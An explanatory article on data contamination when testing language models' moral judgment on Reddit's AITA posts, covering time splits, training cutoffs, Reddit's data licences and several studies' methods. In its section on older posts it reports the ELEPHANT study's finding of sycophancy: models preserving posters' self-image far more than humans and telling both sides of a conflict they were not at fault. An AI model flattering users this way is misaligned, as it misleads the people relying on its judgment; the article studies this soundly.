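# Testing language models on posts newer than their training data: contamination, cutoff dates and moral judgment

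## What contamination is and why the date of a post matters

Contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains the items used to test it, their answers, or close copies of either. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, to fit a very large collection of existing text. If that collection includes the test, a good score may reflect memory rather than what the researcher hoped to measure. This is a familiar problem with exam questions, and it also affects tests of moral judgment, because researchers often take both the dilemmas and the reference answers from a public forum.

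The forum is r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a user-run community on the discussion site Reddit. A user describes a conflict from their own life and asks who was at fault. Readers reply with one of five labels: YTA ("you're the asshole", the poster is at fault), NTA ("not the asshole", the other party is), ESH ("everyone sucks here"), NAH ("no assholes here") or INFO (more information needed). Readers also vote comments up or down, and the forum's official verdict, or "crowd verdict", is the label in the single comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes).

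*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reprinted one such post. The poster's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asked the poster to buy her Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. The shop kept it locked up, so the buyer had to ask a member of staff. The poster refused and told her to do it herself. The top comment gave YTA, arguing that this kind of challenge is fine when a sister wants a cup of coffee, but not when an unwanted pregnancy is at stake. Of the seven language models that judged the same post, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave YTA, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 gave NTA, GPT-4 and Mistral gave NAH, and Gemma gave ESH.

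Two of the seven models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, matched the crowd. If GPT-3.5's training data did not include the thread, its match is weak evidence that it weighs such a situation roughly as the forum does. Llama 2's match is hardly evidence at all, since it gave YTA to 79.2% of all the posts in the study. If the training data did include the thread, the match could be recall, and a one-word answer is not enough to tell. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried to rule out recall by using posts from October 2022 to March 2023, which to the best of their knowledge were too recent to be in the models' training data.

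### What a model can pick up from one thread

Developers train a model in two broad stages, and a thread can enter the training data at either. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across web pages, books, code and other sources. In post-training, the developer tunes the model on example answers and on feedback about which answers people prefer. Post-training uses far less text, but the text may be newer. If a user pastes an AITA story into a chatbot and rates the reply, and the developer trains on such conversations, the story could enter the next model's post-training data long after pre-training has ended.

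A single thread contains several things worth keeping apart, because they would help a model in different ways:

- The text of the post. Alone it gives the model no answer, only familiarity with the story.
- The comments, which carry arguments as well as votes. In the Plan B thread the top comment turned entirely on what the sister was trying to buy, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen observed that most of the models drew nothing from that detail. A model trained on the thread could reproduce the commenter's point, and a researcher grading explanations would credit it with an insight that belonged to a Reddit user.
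- The verdict label. Anyone who copies the top comment normally copies the label with it, and research datasets often store the label in a column of its own.
- Retellings elsewhere. The Plan B post is itself an example: since the end of January 2025 its text, the crowd's verdict and the seven models' answers have all stood in a public research paper. A developer could exclude every page of Reddit and still train on it.

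A post's story, comments and votes may be collected at different times. A program that copies the page an hour after the post goes up will collect the story and perhaps a few comments, before voting has settled which comment ranks first.

All of this is item-level exposure, in which the model was trained on this particular post, its comments or a retelling of it. Genre-level exposure is broader. The model has learned the forum's conventions and usual verdicts from many posts of the same kind, but may not have been trained on the test post itself. Even crude genre knowledge can help a model match the crowd's verdicts. In the sample that Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected, the crowd's verdict was NTA for 76.4% of posts, so a program that always answered NTA would match the crowd about three times in four.

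An older experiment suggests how much further knowledge of the genre can take a model. In *‘Am I the Bad One’?*, Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022) fine-tuned several language models of modest size on AITA posts paired with their verdicts. To simplify the task, they merged YTA and ESH into one class, since the poster is to blame in both. Their best models predicted the crowd's judgment with 87% accuracy and a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.77 (guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction 1), so the models were not just naming the more common class. If the test posts were separate from the training posts, as they ordinarily are in such work, the models had learned how the forum tends to judge. The researchers treated the task as predicting the majority judgment of one forum, and warned against drawing conclusions about the moral capabilities of language models in general.

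### How Reddit text gets into training data

Few developers publish their training data, and even those who publish their models often withhold it, as Groeneveld and colleagues (2024) note in *OLMo*. Their own release is a valuable exception because it includes both a language model and its pre-training data, a corpus named Dolma. *Dolma* (Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes the corpus as three trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English from web documents, scientific papers, code, books, social media and encyclopedias. *OLMo*'s breakdown by source lists Reddit as the "social media" entry.

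That confirms that the OLMo models were trained on Reddit text. It is weaker evidence that they were trained on any given AITA thread, because the team also removed duplicates and filtered the text for quality and content. The content filter may have removed some AITA threads because the forum's name contains a swear word. The OLMo team chose sources that they considered common in large-scale pre-training, which is decent indirect evidence that Reddit text is widespread in other developers' training data, but not evidence about any particular closed model.

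Research datasets are a second route, and a more worrying one for moral tests, because they store each story with its answer. Alhassan and colleagues collected about 175,000 AITA posts from January 2020 to mid-December 2021, recording each post's title, body, time of posting, score and final verdict. They built on public code by O'Brien, who had made an earlier AITA dataset in 2020, and they also mention Scruples, a dataset one half of which comes from the forum. Such datasets would be convenient for a developer who wanted examples of moral judgment for post-training, but their existence doesn't show that any large developer has used them this way.

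In its early 2024 filing for a stock-market listing, Reddit described its content as "a foundational part" of how many leading models had been trained, according to HotHardware's *Reddit's IPO Filing Reveals A $91M Loss And An Investing Twist*. Reddit was selling that content at the time, so the description is also a sales pitch. Its contracts are firmer evidence. Fortune (2024) reported from the same filing that Reddit had signed data licences in January 2024 worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years.

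Two of the buyers are known by name. Google and Reddit announced their agreement on 22 February 2024, as Hamilton reported in *Reddit has struck a $60m deal with Google* (2024). In its own announcement, *An expanded partnership with Reddit*, Google wrote that it now had access to Reddit's Data API, which delivers posts in structured form and in real time, and that this would help it to "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit content. Google added that the deal did not change its use of publicly crawlable content, which it said included training, so the licence added to whatever Google was already collecting from the open web.

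The agreement with OpenAI is less explicit about training. In a joint statement posted on 16 May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), the two companies said that OpenAI would use the same Data API to bring Reddit content to ChatGPT and to help its tools "better understand and showcase" that content, especially on recent topics. They did not mention training. IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*, from the summer of 2026, reports that the licence allows OpenAI to train ChatGPT on Reddit discussions. This is probably true, but the source is a press report, whereas for Google we have the company's own words.

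While granting these licences, Reddit was restricting other access to its data. Willison (2024) noted that from about 25 June 2024 Reddit's robots.txt, the file in which a site states what automated crawlers may collect, barred all crawlers from the whole site, although Google's crawler appeared to receive a different version. Reddit has since sued Anthropic, Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, accusing them of collecting its data illegally. On 29 October 2026 its chief executive outlined a plan to require a login for most content, as reported in The Straits Times' *Reddit search traffic slumps, will push visitor sign-ins to curb AI scraping*. Reddit was still licensing data to both OpenAI and Google at the time. Before mid-2024, test designers could reasonably treat an AITA thread as about equally available to all developers, but a recent post may now be far easier for one developer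 to obtain than for another.

### The reasoning behind the time split

Since outsiders mostly cannot inspect the training data, researchers test the model only on posts written after its training ended, a procedure known as a time split. The argument for this uses two dates. Let *w* be the day a user wrote the post, and *e* the last day the developer added new text to any stage of the model's training.

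1. Training can adjust the weights only to text that already exists. The model can therefore have learned the post only if *w* ≤ *e*.
2. The comments, the verdict and any retelling come later than the post. If *w* > *e*, the model cannot have learned those either.
3. So when *w* > *e*, a match between the model's verdict and the crowd's is not recall of that thread.

This argument doesn't require knowing what the developer collected, filtered or bought. But it assumes that the story first appeared on the date of the post. A user can repost an old story, their own or somebody else's, and the copy will carry a new date. Step 2 then fails, because comments on the earlier version may predate *e*. The argument also assumes that the model works from its weights alone. A chatbot with a search tool can look up the thread during the test, and the stated purpose of OpenAI's agreement is to bring current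 Reddit discussions into ChatGPT. Researchers can prevent this by switching search off or using a version of the model without it.

The larger assumption is that the researcher knows *e*. Outsiders almost never do, and they have three other dates to choose from.

The stated cutoff is the date a developer gives as the end of a model's training data or knowledge. In this field, a "post-cutoff post" is one written after the stated cutoff of the model being tested. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examine how reliable these dates are for testing models that predict future events. The same problem arises there, because a model that already knows the outcome is not forecasting. They point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to certify that a model has seen nothing later. The date may cover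 only pre-training, and post-training may add newer material. Some developers, including Mistral, give no explicit date.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then told it in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that its cutoff was November 2023, and asked again. It gave the correct date, 15 November, which the two governments had announced only on 8 November. The example is only suggestive because, as they concede, a visit by Xi that November was already under discussion in October, and the model could have guessed the day.

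The effective cutoff is the date at which a model's knowledge of a given source fades, as measured by testing. One model can have several. If a developer's copy of Reddit ends a year before its copy of the news, the model can answer questions about an election but not about that month's AITA threads. A time split based on the stated cutoff only loses some usable posts if the effective cutoff is earlier, but it can admit contaminated posts if the effective cutoff is later. A model's overall knowledge of Reddit may drop sharply after some month even if its training data includes a few hundred later threads, from post-training or from retellings, so an effective cutoff cannot be used to rule out contamination of any single post.

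The release date, *r*, is the day on which the developer publishes a fixed version of the model. The developer finishes training that version before publishing it, so *e* ≤ *r*. If *w* > *r*, then *w* > *e*, and the argument holds without relying on anyone's account of the training data. This is why Paleka and colleagues call the release date "a strict upper bound" on a model's knowledge. The stated cutoff provides no such bound, because it can fall before or after *e*. Suppose a model has the same dates as that GPT-4o version, and its developer collected user feedback in the spring of 2024. An AITA post from December 2023 would be a post-cutoff post but could still be in the post-training data, while a post from September 2024 could not, because it was written after the model's release.

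The rule holds for fixed weights. This is easy to ensure for models that anyone can download, since the file does not change. For models offered through a company's service, Paleka and colleagues find that the vast majority of providers keep the weights behind a version label unchanged after release. Researchers therefore have to record the dated version and not just the product name, which the company may later attach to a newer model. Paleka and colleagues single out system prompts as an exception, because a company can rewrite them at any time. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. This is a minor concern for AITA posts, since companies have no reason to put them in a system prompt.

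The rule is safe, but it discards every post between *e* and *r*, most of which may not be in the model's training data. For a model released last week, it leaves almost nothing to test on. A compromise is to add a buffer of a few months to the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues consider this prudent, but they also observe that stated cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so the buffer increasingly ends at the release date anyway.

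### What newer posts leave open

If posts are definitely newer than a model's training data, the model has not learned their threads, and a researcher can report how it judged them. The researcher also has to assume that the newer posts are otherwise comparable to older ones before drawing further conclusions, such as that a lower score on the newer posts reveals contamination or that the result would carry over to AITA as a whole.

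Older and newer posts may differ for reasons unrelated to contamination. Alhassan and colleagues, citing earlier work, list as one of Reddit's advantages that active forums keep evolving as users post, which gives researchers a steady supply of new data. That evolution can also change the topics, the people who comment and how severely they judge. A login requirement of the kind Reddit now plans could change who reads the forum. Newer posts may also have less reliable verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen dropped posts with a score below 25, partly because some were too new for enough users to have commented. A verdict based on a few early votes is noisier than one that has had months to settle, so a model could match it less often even without contamination.

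Using only posts newer than the training data also doesn't remove genre-level exposure, because a model trained on years of AITA threads applies what it learned there to new posts. Knowledge of the forum is a legitimate way to predict its verdicts, but it makes agreement with the crowd hard to interpret if the researcher wants to know whether the model reaches sensible moral judgments by itself. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar circularity in forecasting, where a model said to match human forecasters may have copied their published forecasts. A copied forecast can still be checked against what eventually happens, but on AITA the crowd's verdict is the answer key, so a model that has absorbed the crowd's habits will score well whether or not those habits are good.

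## Studies that test models on dated moral dilemmas from Reddit

Sachdeva and van Nuenen, both at the University of California, Berkeley, have applied the time split to AITA in three studies. In each study they used posts from a range of dates that they assumed was later than the models' training data, though they worded this claim slightly differently each time. Other researchers have used older posts and accepted the risk that models had seen them in training, or have rewritten posts to make them harder for a model to recognise.

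### Seven models and posts from 2022 and 2023

Sachdeva and van Nuenen began their January 2025 study, which includes the Plan B post, with 13,205 posts from 1 October 2022 to 26 March 2023. Dropping low-scoring, deleted and very short posts left 10,826, with 476,183 comments. They gave seven models each post and the forum's definitions of the five labels, and asked for a label and a one-paragraph explanation. They ran every post three times per model, but only twice with GPT-4 to save money.

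The researchers qualify their choice of dates with "to the best of our knowledge". They say they picked model versions whose training data did not overlap with the window, but add in brackets that this information was not available for all models. In the results section, they drop the caveat and describe the posts as "selected to ensure" that the models had not trained on them. The method supports only the cautious wording, because the researchers are guessing from the timing wherever a developer discloses no dates.

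The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the matches that two judges would produce by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. The correction makes a big difference here because a program that always answered NTA would match the crowd on 76.4% of posts but get an alpha of about −0.1. GPT-4 had the highest agreement with the crowd, at 0.34, followed by PaLM 2 (0.21), Claude Haiku (0.17), GPT-3.5 (0.16) and Gemma (−0.03). Llama 2 (−0.29) and Mistral (−0.52) disagreed with the crowd systematically.

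GPT-4's alpha and its mix of verdicts imply that it matched the crowd on roughly 73 or 74% of posts. The always-NTA program matched slightly more, but GPT-4 was much better at identifying posts where the crowd chose a different verdict. A model that had learned most of these threads and could retrieve their verdicts would presumably have done far better, so GPT-4 probably wasn't recalling most of them. Recall on a minority of posts would be hard to detect from these figures.

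GPT-4's disagreement with the crowd was also fairly stable. Its alpha with itself across repeated runs was 0.85, and Claude Haiku's was 0.89, both well above the agreement between any two different models. The seven models as a group followed forum opinion better than most of them did individually. When more of them chose the same label for a post, NTA or YTA, a larger share of commenters had chosen it too.

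The explanations offer a little evidence against copying. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared word use with a standard similarity measure on which identical texts score 1. Explanations by different models scored between 0.25 and 0.40 when compared with each other, but only 0.13 to 0.15 when compared with what Reddit users had written. The models rarely, if ever, reproduced comments word for word, but they could still have restated remembered arguments in their own style, which this measure would not detect.

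Mistral may have scored poorly because it misread the forum's use of "asshole", which simply marks who was at fault. It gave NAH or ESH to about three quarters of the posts, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that its explanations focused on whether anyone really deserved to be called an "asshole". They ask whether the other models inferred the forum's convention from the instructions or had already learned it from their training data. Using posts newer than the training data can't settle this, because the models could have learned the convention from older posts.

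### Two studies of posts from early 2025

The researchers' next study required newer models, and therefore newer posts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had language models argue with each other about who was to blame. They collected 3,272 posts from January to March 2025 and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. They first posted the paper in October 2025 under the title *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*.

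In the synchronous format, two models judged a post independently, then read each other's verdict and explanation and could revise their own, for up to four rounds. In the round-robin format, the models answered in turn, so the second saw the first's verdict before giving its own. The models behaved very differently in the two formats. In synchronous debates, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in 3.1% of cases against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of its debates against GPT-4.1 and Gemini in 41.2%. GPT-4.1 agreed much more readily in round-robin debates. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude went first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

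Sachdeva and van Nuenen claim that the posts were recent enough at collection to be "likely excluded" from the models' training data. They add that the three models were the most advanced non-reasoning models available that met the dataset's cutoff, and refer to an appendix, but it lists version names and settings without any training dates. Two of the names include dates, 19 February 2025 for Claude and 14 April 2025 for GPT-4.1. The period the posts come from starts before these dates, so release dates alone can't rule out that the two models were trained on some of the posts. At least for these two models, the claim depends on what the developers say about training.

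Contamination is a smaller threat to this study than to its predecessor, because the main results measure how often a model gives way in debate, and to which opponent, without using the crowd's verdict as an answer key. Choosing disputed posts also helps. When commenters split nearly evenly, the official verdict is just the top comment's label, so memorizing it would reveal little about what most readers thought. A model trained on a thread might hold to its first verdict more firmly, which would look like stubbornness in debate, but it is hard to see how that could explain GPT-4.1's reversal between the two formats on the same posts.

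The study deliberately chose disputed posts, so its rates of agreement and revision don't carry over to ordinary AITA threads. The researchers also ran each debate only once, to limit costs. The verdicts depended on the setting even without any argument. When Gemini judged the 1,000 posts alone, it gave NTA to about 27% of them, compared with about 51% in the opening round of the debates, before it had seen an opponent's answer. Its solo and opening verdicts matched on only 53 or 54% of the posts, compared with 85 to 87% for GPT-4.1.

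*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) examines that sensitivity. It uses 2,939 posts from the same three months to test whether a model's verdict stays the same under changes that do not alter the moral conflict. The source and length filter also match those of the debate study, so the two sets of posts probably overlap heavily, and a mistake about the dates would affect both.

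They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make eleven altered versions of each post:

- Three versions had surface edits, such as a removed sentence or an irrelevant remark about the weather.
- Six had a short addition meant to push the blame one way, for instance that most people the narrator talked to say they overreacted.
- Two had a changed point of view. One retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but dropped the forum's vocabulary, so that a question beginning "AITA for" became one beginning "Am I at fault for".

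GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged the versions, giving 129,156 verdicts. The researchers counted a verdict as flipped if it differed from the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. They compared the flip rates with a noise floor, the rate at which a model's verdict changes when the post doesn't. This ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek and averaged 8.3%. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, so they had about as much effect as running the same post again. The additions that pushed blame flipped 10.8%, and the changes in point of view flipped 24.3%.

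van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat narrative perspective as morally relevant. The two point-of-view versions suggest a complication. The third-person retelling flipped 27.3% of verdicts, but the version that stayed in the first person flipped 21.3%, so most of the effect appeared without any change of narrator. That version did remove the signs that the text came from AITA. Perhaps the models judge differently when they are not reminded of the forum, which would be a consequence of genre-level exposure.

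The prompt could also explain the result, since the researchers tailored their evaluation prompts to the format of each version. In a separate test on unaltered posts, moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary posts, because the researchers balanced the sample for that test across kinds of verdict, which gave extra weight to ambiguous cases. The design doesn't separate the effect of removing the forum's vocabulary from the effect of changing the prompt. A version that kept the original prompt and replaced only the vocabulary would help separate them.

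They write that they chose the date window "to reduce overlap with many publicly documented training snapshots". This is the weakest claim of the three, and it seems about right: some training dates are public, many are not, and the window lowers a risk of unknown size. They don't list contamination as a limitation. The omission is understandable, because here too the main comparison is of a model with itself on two versions of one story. They should still have mentioned it, since a model that recognised the original post might be less likely to recognise the retelling.

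### Working with older posts

The best-known study to use AITA posts without restricting their dates is *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. *ELEPHANT* defines sycophancy broadly as preserving the user's "face", or desired self-image. A model can do this by offering emotional validation, hedging instead of giving clear advice, or accepting a doubtful premise. The study tested eleven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

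One part of the test uses 2,000 AITA posts where the consensus was YTA. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' answers with top-voted human comments, using GPT-4o as a scorer after checking it against human annotators. The models preserved the poster's face 46 percentage points more often than the humans did. Another part uses 1,591 posts where the crowd sided with the poster. GPT-4o wrote a second version of each post from the point of view of the party the crowd had blamed. A model with a consistent view of the conflict should clear one side and blame the other. In 48% of cases, the models told both sides that they were not at fault.

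The AITA posts in *Social Sycophancy* are not recent. In the paper's first version, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that they took the posts from existing collections, including O'Brien's 2020 dataset, and retrieved the top comments through Reddit's API. The 2,000 YTA posts in the current version are presumably the same ones. Some of these threads had therefore been public for about five years before the tested models came out, and had circulated as a dataset with the verdicts attached.

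This would be a serious flaw in a test of how well models match the crowd, but it matters less here because a model that had memorized the YTA verdicts would tend to blame the poster, and the researchers found the opposite. The flipped stories in the paired posts also never appeared on Reddit, so there was no thread to memorize. The original posts did appear there, however, and a model that had memorized an original's NTA verdict might repeat it for the flipped version, which would inflate the 48%.

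An old, fixed collection is useful because researchers can download it without asking Reddit for anything, the votes have settled, and different teams can test different models on the same items. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) shows that the collection was still in use in November 2026. The researchers sampled 1,000 of ELEPHANT's YTA posts and 1,000 of its pairs to compare answers from a chat interface with answers from the default API. Because the posts are so old, such a comparison requires web search to be switched off in the chat interface.

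Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-world Scenarios*, used 847 top-rated posts from 2018 to 2025. Highly rated posts have attracted many voters, so their verdicts should be comparatively reliable. But they are also the posts that people are most likely to have copied, retold and discussed elsewhere, and most of the date range is before the training cutoffs of recent models. Using such posts is riskier for a study of agreement between models and people than for ELEPHANT.

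### Rewriting posts and filtering out the recognisable ones

If a post may have been in a model's training data, a researcher can change the post instead of looking for a newer one. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 22,451 AITA posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. The posts are fairly recent, but the researchers don't rely on the dates to rule out memorization. They reason that developers train models extensively on Reddit, so a model's verdict may reflect "memorized patterns rather than genuine moral reasoning". They also argue that models tend to side with the narrator.

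They dealt with both worries in two steps. First they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post more abstractly, keeping the story but removing phrasing typical of AITA. Then they asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether the retelling still resembled AITA content, and discarded any post it flagged even once. This left 1,618 dilemmas, or 7.2% of the posts.

GPT-4o-mini flagged almost 93% of the posts even after a rewrite intended to disguise them. The genre may be very hard to hide, since a long account of a wedding, an inheritance or a difficult flatmate that ends in a request for judgment may be enough to identify it. But the model might also flag many dilemmas that have nothing to do with Reddit. Without knowing how often it does, we can't tell how much of the 93% reflects recognition rather than a low threshold for flagging.

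The filter checks only whether a story resembles an AITA post, and a model can miss that resemblance even if it trained on the story. Removing names, phrasing and incidental detail should make a specific thread harder to recall, so the rewrite probably gives some protection against exposure to individual posts, but the filter doesn't check for that exposure. A time split does roughly the opposite, protecting against exposure to individual posts while leaving the genre recognizable. Researchers could combine the two by rewriting posts that are newer than the model's release.

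Russo and colleagues used the surviving dilemmas to compare the distributions of human and model opinion. For each dilemma, they asked a model for as many judgments as there were human ones, then took the difference between the shares of human and model judgments that found the conduct acceptable. The GPT models came closest among single models, with an average difference of 0.25, or 25 percentage points. Claude models averaged 0.28, and pooling the answers of several models lowered the average to 0.22. The models agreed with people where people largely agreed with each other. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap for GPT models grew to about 0.34 because a model would often repeat the same judgment.

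The models' explanations also drew on a narrower set of values than the human comments did. Ten values, led by autonomy, care and well-being, made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations, whereas the ten most common values in the human comments made up 35.2% of the values in those comments.

Some of the measured gap between people and models may come from the rewording. The human judgments in this dataset are reactions to the original posts, while the models judged the retellings, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's flip rates suggest that rewording alone can change a fifth or more of a model's verdicts. Russo and colleagues checked the rewrites with human readers. One group read originals and another read retellings, and both answered multiple-choice questions about who the narrator was, what the issue was and which action was in dispute. Their answers agreed 86 to 92% of the time,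 with no significant difference between the groups. This is good evidence that the retellings preserved the facts, but it doesn't show that readers of both versions would have blamed the same person.

The filter discarded 93% of the material, which may have changed the mix of dilemmas. The researchers report that 63% of the comments on the remaining dilemmas were YTA and 27% were NTA, whereas NTA dominates on AITA as a whole. The reported figures must contain an error, because the researchers kept only those two labels and the shares should add up to 100%. The labels may also be reversed. If the figures are even roughly right, the filter left a set of stories in which the crowd mostly blamed the narrator, and results from that set are weak evidence about typical posts.

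In Russo and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting and filtering. It was also one of the models tested, and its judgments were among the closest to the human ones. Models may favour text they generated themselves, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not use Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote their altered posts, as a judge. The same concern applies to GPT-4o-mini. In one comparison condition, Russo and colleagues also told the models to respond as members of the AITA community, which restored the cue that the rewriting had removed.

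### The practical price of fresh posts

Collecting new posts has become harder since Reddit restricted access to its API in April 2023. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gathered the data for their first study just before that, using the API and Pushshift, a large archive of Reddit posts and comments, but they couldn't guarantee that Pushshift returned every top-level comment. For the debate study, they took post identifiers from AcademicTorrents, a site where researchers share large datasets, and then requested the posts from Reddit, with up to 100 top-level comments each. They did this partly for ethical reasons, because a request to Reddit shows whether the user has since deleted the post. As a result, the sample contains only posts that were still available when the data was collected, and people whom the crowd judged harshly may be more likely to delete theirs.

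Large samples are still possible despite the restrictions. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, or about 3,700 a month. The debate study's sample from early 2025 has about 1,100 a month, and Alhassan and colleagues collected over 7,000 a month from 2020 and 2021. These teams filtered their data differently and the forum's traffic may have changed, so the numbers don't measure the effect of Reddit's rules. But they suggest that a recent sample may include only some of what people posted, and a researcher who relies on the available posts can't easily tell what is missing.

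Recent posts may also have few comments, which matters most when a study uses the spread of opinion and not just the top verdict. Suppose one reader in five would dissent from the majority on a post. If ten people comment, there is about a 12% chance that four or more will dissent, making the post look contested. If a hundred people comment, the chance that forty or more will dissent is close to zero. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ranked posts by this spread, and the steps they list include no minimum number of comments, so some of the 1,000 "most disputed" posts may have made the list only because few people commented. Waiting for more comments would help, but it would also give developers more time to collect the thread for training.

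Posters often add edits or updates that can reveal how readers reacted, which would give the model part of the answer during the test itself. In the debate study, Sachdeva and van Nuenen automatically removed any passage marked as an edit or update. This seems a sensible precaution for any study that uses the crowd's verdict, whatever the age of the posts.

The biggest drawback is that the results soon go out of date. Twenty-two months passed between the last post in the seven-model study and the paper. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and o1, and the other developers had newer models too. Some were cheap enough to test, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen did not use them because the posts were probably in their training data. The study of posts from early 2025 has the same problem. They acknowledge that newer models, which reason at length before answering, have already overtaken the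 ones in their debates.

Collecting new posts avoids contamination for a while, but makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. GPT-4 gave NTA to 75% of the posts from 2022 and 2023, and GPT-4.1, judging alone, gave it to about 76% of the disputed posts from 2025. The two studies used different models, posts and selection methods, so the similarity means very little. Researchers who keep a fixed set like ELEPHANT can compare models over time, but later models have had more opportunity to train on it.

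Other teams need a published dataset to check a study's results, but publication further shortens the dataset's useful life because it opens another route into training data, even for developers who have no licence from Reddit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva planned to publish their dilemmas on Hugging Face, a public host for models and datasets, together with the labels, the models' verdicts and information about the comments. Somewhat at odds with this plan, they write in their ethics statement that they limited access to authorised researchers for privacy reasons.

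## What developers disclose about their training dates

Most large developers publish a date for their models, but the date usually describes how recent a model's knowledge is, not when the developer stopped adding training text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page in its developer documentation, gives a "knowledge cutoff" of 30 April 2026. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September 2026. The knowledge cutoff doesn't show whether any stage of training used text from after April, which a researcher needs to know to test the model on AITA posts from June.

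### Knowledge dates and training dates

Anthropic has been more careful than most developers because it has published two dates per model. Its *Models overview* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" as "the broader date range of training data used". One version of the page gave August 2025 and January 2026 for one model, and February and July 2025 for another, a gap of five months in each case. *Premium museum expansion · Provider catalog*, a hobbyist's web page and not an authoritative source, lists the same pairs of dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

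The relevant date for a time split is the training date. People keep writing about an event for years, so any collection covers recent events thinly, and a model may have learned little about the last months of its training data. But most comments on an AITA thread arrive within days, so a copy made in the last month of collection could already include the verdict.

Anthropic's pages don't consistently distinguish a model's reliable knowledge cutoff from its training data cutoff. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for users, states that Sonnet 4.6 "was trained on data up until August 2025", but that date is the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. For Haiku 4.5, the same page gives July 2025, which is the training data cutoff. A researcher who relied on the help page would treat posts from September 2025 to January 2026 as newer than Sonnet 4.6's training data, although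 Anthropic's more detailed documentation puts those months within the period that data covers.

Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5 went through "substantial post-training" and that its training data may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted the company to use. An AITA story pasted by a user could reach a model late this way. Anthropic's definition of the training data cutoff does not specify whether the cutoff covers such material.

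Anthropic's documentation now lists a single date, June 2026, for its newest models (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) and links to the company's Transparency Hub for the separate knowledge and training cutoffs. The single date is almost certainly the knowledge cutoff, so anyone planning a time split will need to check the hub for the training cutoff.

Google, Meta and xAI have tended to give one date per model. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, ten months before release. Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave August 2024 as the cutoff for pre-training data and no date for post-training. xAI gave November 2024 for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, although it released them almost five months apart. The shared date could be right for pre-training if the two models had a common base, but researchers could not tell from it how recent the material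 in Grok 4's later training was.

Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have disclosed less. Mistral's model card for Small 3 included a date only in a line of its suggested system prompt, which gave 1 October 2023 as the last update to the model's knowledge base. Mistral used the same line for Small 3.1 and may simply have copied it. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 and Alibaba's on Qwen3 gave the size of the pre-training data, 14.8 trillion and 36 trillion tokens respectively, but no end date.

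| Developer | Model and release | Date given | What the date covers | Document and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Knowledge | Model page, undated |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Probably knowledge; separate dates in the Transparency Hub | Models overview, undated |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | August 2025 and January 2026 | Reliable knowledge and training data, respectively | Earlier models overview, undated |
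| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | January 2025 | Knowledge | Developer documentation, November 2025 |
| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | August 2024 | Pre-training data | Model card, April 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | November 2024 | Knowledge | Developer documentation, July 2025 |
| Mistral | Small 3, January 2025 | 1 October 2023 | "Knowledge base", in a suggested system prompt | Model card, January 2025 |
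| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | None | | Technical report, December 2024 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, April 2025 | None | | Technical report, May 2025 |

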